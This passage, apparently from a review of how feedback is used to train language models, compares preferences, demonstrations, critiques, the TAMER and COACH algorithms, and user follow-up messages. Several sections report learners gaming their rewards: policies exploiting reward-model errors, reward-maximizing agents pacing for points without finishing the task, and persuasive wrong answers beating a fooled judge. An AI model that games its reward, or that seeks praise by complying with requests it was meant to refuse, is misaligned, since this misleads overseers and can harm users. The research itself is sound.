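| 10 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

A learner can get more from an instruction by inferring why the speaker chose it. "Take the firm red one" suggests that firmness or redness is good, or both. Sumers et al. built a learner that makes this kind of inference from both instructions and descriptions. In an experiment with people, their model of the speaker predicted what participants said, and the learner recovered the rewards participants had in mind. Combining this method with ordinary reinforcement learning also reduced the reward lost while the learner was still improving.

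The same trade-off applies to critiques. "Write 102 here" corrects one answer to the pens problem. A more general critique, such as "check a multiplication by splitting it into tens and units", may help with many problems, but only if the policy can apply the advice.

### Where the measures agree and conflict

The evidence agrees most clearly on long problems that the policy seldom solves. A score on these problems carries almost no information and leaves a huge number of solutions to try, while a mark or correction sharply reduces that number. Consistent with this, the policies in Song and colleagues' experiments learned far more from critiques than from scores on puzzles they almost always failed at first. When the policy already solves short problems about half the time, a score carries nearly one bit, and richer feedback has a smaller advantage.

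The measures differ most on demonstrations. A demonstration carries the most bits and ends the search immediately, and a few demonstrations narrow the possible rewards more than a few comparisons do. But demonstrations can't show how the teacher would rank two flawed responses. This doesn't matter once a policy can produce the best response, but until then it matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning has to reward the policy's flawed responses according to how close they come.

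Theory and training results conflict on marks. In Xu and colleagues' puzzle, knowing where the first error is makes an exponential difference, yet several policies trained on step scores collapsed into empty or repetitive responses. The puzzle's learner searches for the solution and always gets truthful feedback, whereas those policies could exploit a reward model's mistakes. Marks do add information, but the training algorithm doesn't necessarily use it as intended.

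All these comparisons also count a demonstration and a preference as one item each, although they take very different amounts of time. At the speeds Wu and colleagues reported, workers could supply about 70 preferences in the time they need to write five demonstrations, since comparing four answers gives up to six preferences. In Larian and colleagues' grid, 15 to 20 preferences narrowed the rewards almost as much as the same number of demonstrations. The two tasks are too different for an exact calculation, but demonstrations could easily lose their small-budget advantage if the budget were measured in hours.

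## What people can supply, and the limits of the teacher

Preferences leave out a lot of information, but developers keep collecting them, partly because they are cheap and partly because people can often judge work that they couldn't produce or fix themselves.

### Judging without being able to produce

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, made this argument for robots and games. Some robots have too many moving parts for a person to control by hand, and flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert, so most people can't demonstrate either task. But someone who can't fly the helicopter can still see it wobbling. Advice can also be hard to give, because a trainer sometimes knows that a program did badly without knowing why. With their system, TAMER, a person only has to watch and press one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Nineteen people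 used it to train a simulated car to climb a hill, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

Some problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. But finding a subtle gap in a long proof may take as much skill as writing the proof.

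### The generation-verification gap

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal version of this idea to explain a puzzle about reward models. Developers can train a policy directly on preferences with DPO (offline training) or through a reward model that scores the policy's new responses (online training). Online training usually works better, even though it adds no human judgements and processing data can't create information that wasn't in it.

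In theory, the two routes can be equivalent. Any policy π defines a reward for a response y, namely the sum of its log-probabilities:

r_π(y) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies define in this way, and training finds the optimum at each stage, both routes end at the same policy. They then compared the routes by training Pythia language models to summarise posts. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used the DPO loss, so the loss can't explain any difference. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the preferences or only a fraction.

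Their explanation is that a rule for recognising good summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, and that networks learn simple rules from less data. They call this difference a generation-verification gap. It could matter in a maze, for example, where a learner can judge routes once it has seen enough examples to work out that good ones reach the exit without crossing a wall, but must learn which way to turn in every cell to walk the maze directly. Once the reward model has learned the simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

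If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used summaries only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. Second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference summary. A reward model for this measure would have to encode the reference for every post, which would make the best summary trivial to write. Online training gave no improvement in this test, although a second pass of offline training helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

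These tests support the explanation but don't settle it. All of them involve summaries, and two-word summaries may leave little for any method to improve. The theory also predicts that the advantage disappears with enough preferences, but the dataset was too small to show this. Finally, the theory concerns how much data a network needs, not how hard the judging is for a person. For example, a person might choose between two stories in seconds by a standard that no small network could learn.

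### The teacher's ceiling

Imitation trains a policy to match its teacher, so a policy that copies the teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. A person who judges responses instead can recognize one that is better than any they could write.

But an imitator can sometimes outperform its teacher. Suppose a teacher gets each of the three steps in the pens problem right 90% of the time, with errors scattered over many wrong numbers. The teacher solves the problem 73% of the time. A perfect imitator gives the right number a probability of 0.9 at each step, so if it always writes the most probable number, it solves the problem every time. This works only when errors are scattered. If the teacher nearly always makes the same error, such as writing 112, the imitator will always make it. Corrections can also help a learner outperform its teacher, since coactive learning can approach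 the best response even when each edit is only a small improvement.

Evaluative feedback is also limited by the differences a judge can notice. Knox and Stone had nine people use a method called TAMER to train programs to play Tetris. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines, improving much faster than earlier programs that learned from the game's own score. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they couldn't make the program play any better. Other programs, which used only the score to search for good strategies over thousands of games, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The gap is only weak evidence of a limit in human judgement, because the simple model that TAMER trained may have reached its own limit first.

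A judge who mistakes persuasive answers for good ones causes a more serious problem. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, 75% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but so persuasive that one judge ranks them above the right ones. Here is how often two judges would pick a right answer:

| Answers to choose from | Judge who can't be fooled | Judge who prefers the persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|
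| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 4% |

Choosing the best of a few answers helps with either judge. When there are many answers to choose from, the second judge nearly always picks one that is persuasive but wrong. This is over-optimization with a person in place of the reward model. A likely real example is people voting for answers that flatter their beliefs.

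### Rewards as messages

Experiments on how people teach suggest that they often don't intend their scores as a measure of quality for the policy to maximize, which is how this discussion has treated them so far.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. People could respond to each step with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. If an owner gives a treat for every step towards the house, a dog that understands the treat as "yes, that way" learns the route, but a dog that wants as many treats as possible learns to step back and forth along the path, collecting a treat each time it moves forward, and never enters the house. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

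In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one of these cycles. The researchers weighed scolding against praise using each person's own answers about which combinations a dog would like. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, perhaps because they were teaching "stay on the path" before the full route.

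The researchers then tested whether teachers would change their approach if it failed. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained learning programs. Some programs maximized reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. If π* is a possible target behaviour and fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, the second kind of program computes

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

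The program assigns a higher probability to a target if a teacher who wanted that target would have been likely to give the feedback it received. Repeated praise for a step raises the probability that the step is right, but doesn't make the program go back and repeat it.

People successfully taught the programs that worked this way. The reward-maximizing programs learned to stay on the path, but often paced along it without entering the house. Their teachers saw this but didn't cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than other teachers did. Simulated teachers who rewarded only reaching the house could train every program, so the task was possible. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

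People also seem to interpret punishment they receive as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

Although writing an essay is very different from walking around a small grid, the language models that Cheng and colleagues trained on summed step scores also collected points without finishing the task. A person who marks "First, let's count the pens" as good probably means it is a fine way to start, and wouldn't want ten more sentences like it.

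### Feedback that depends on the learner

A teacher can also praise an action one day and criticize the same action the next. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed people a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding certain squares. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog walk through the forbidden squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, every group saw it take the detour. The table shows the average feedback on the dog's first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50. For comparison, the middle column gives the advantage of the detour if the three routes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1.

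| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden squares | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| Detour | 0 | −18.3 |
| Best route | −0.5 | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it improved on the dog's earlier bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage, which also compares an action with what the learner usually does. The match is only rough. A dog that kept taking the detour should have received feedback of about zero, but people criticised it, perhaps because they were annoyed that it wasn't improving.

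Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the person's feedback f directly into the policy gradient in place of the advantage:

change in parameters = α × f × ∇log π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate. TAMER instead trains a model to predict the feedback for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Both have to allow for slow human reactions. COACH applies feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with less weight, to its actions before that. TAMER spreads the credit over a short window of recent actions.

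Any positive feedback makes an action more likely under COACH, but under TAMER it can make the action less likely. Suppose that after a burst of rewards, TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer gives it a single reward of 1. TAMER treats this as a new measurement and lowers its prediction for staying still towards 1. Once the prediction falls below 2, the robot starts moving, even though the trainer meant to encourage it to stay still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot.

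COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined skills. One of the researchers did the training, using strategies that COACH was designed to support, so the results show that COACH can work but aren't a fair comparison of the two. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can learn poor behaviour from several kinds of feedback, including advantages, and proved that a modified version converges for all of them.

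A reward model trained on ratings has the same weakness as TAMER if people's standards change. A teacher might praise the answer 10.25 from a model that usually forgets the 30 pens, then criticise the same answer once the model usually reaches 9. Pooling the two ratings gives an average that the teacher never meant. Preferences are probably less affected because the teacher compares each response with the other in the pair, which is another reason to keep using them.

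### Mistakes in critiques

Richer feedback can be wrong in more ways. A mistaken critique can teach the policy a particular falsehood, whereas a mistaken preference pushes it towards the worse of two responses. Suppose a critic claims that 112 − 30 = 82 is wrong, and adding this critique to the prompt lowers the policy's probability of 82 from 0.95 to 0.10. SDPO would then give the correct answer an advantage of −2.25. A critic may also repeat the same false claim about many responses.

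Language models often write critiques that are vague or wrong. In *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), a researcher examined 25 model-written critiques of plans for tables comparing research papers. Six were so generic that they could have applied to almost any plan. Another five looked right at first but rested on faulty reasoning. One, for example, advised merging two columns that covered different subjects. The sample is small and the task unusual, so the 44% total is only a rough indication. In one example from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a model that was supposed to criticise a summary criticised the original article instead.

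People make mistakes too, particularly about details they haven't learned to notice. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that untrained annotators often confused a camera moving forward with a zoom. Both people and models mistook a hand on the right of the picture for the subject's right hand. The researchers worked with more than 100 professionals from film, game design and related fields to define hundreds of visual terms, then trained experts to use them.

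Their process also tests each critique by its result. A model drafts a description of a video, and an expert writes what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revises the description, and the expert keeps changing the critique until the revision is accurate. This catches critiques that sound sensible but lead to bad revisions, as long as the expert can tell when a revision is bad. In their training experiments, results depended heavily on whether critiques were accurate, complete and specific about the repair. Their final model described videos better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so critiques can help train a policy to outperform a strong existing model without experts writing the descriptions.

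### Follow-up messages as feedback

Chatbot users supply critiques without being asked, as when someone replies "Could you label the y-axis?" to a chart that lacks the label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled such replies in 109 conversations from two public collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were mostly testing chatbots, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, 30 of 34 did. Feedback was even more common in later messages, and most of it was negative.

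Collecting this feedback automatically is harder. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model might do better. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has the policy itself classify users' replies as positive, neutral or negative. This requires no annotators but reduces each reply to something like a score.

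To test whether the content of complaints helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for responses that users had complained about. It wrote one set when given the original response and the complaint, and another by answering the first request from scratch. They trained two small models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests.

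| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench and worsened them in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes, which works badly when users have already said exactly what they want. A complaint may also reveal a wish that nobody could have inferred from the first message. Training a policy to satisfy that wish from the first message alone then teaches the policy to add things that most users didn't ask for.

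The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. Training a policy to get more of this kind of praise would make it less safe.

Developers can also use people's behaviour as feedback, such as whether a user replies. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), several such signals improved a chatbot's responses overall, but favouring messages that got a reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people are more likely to answer when provoked. A signal that combined the length of users' replies with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.
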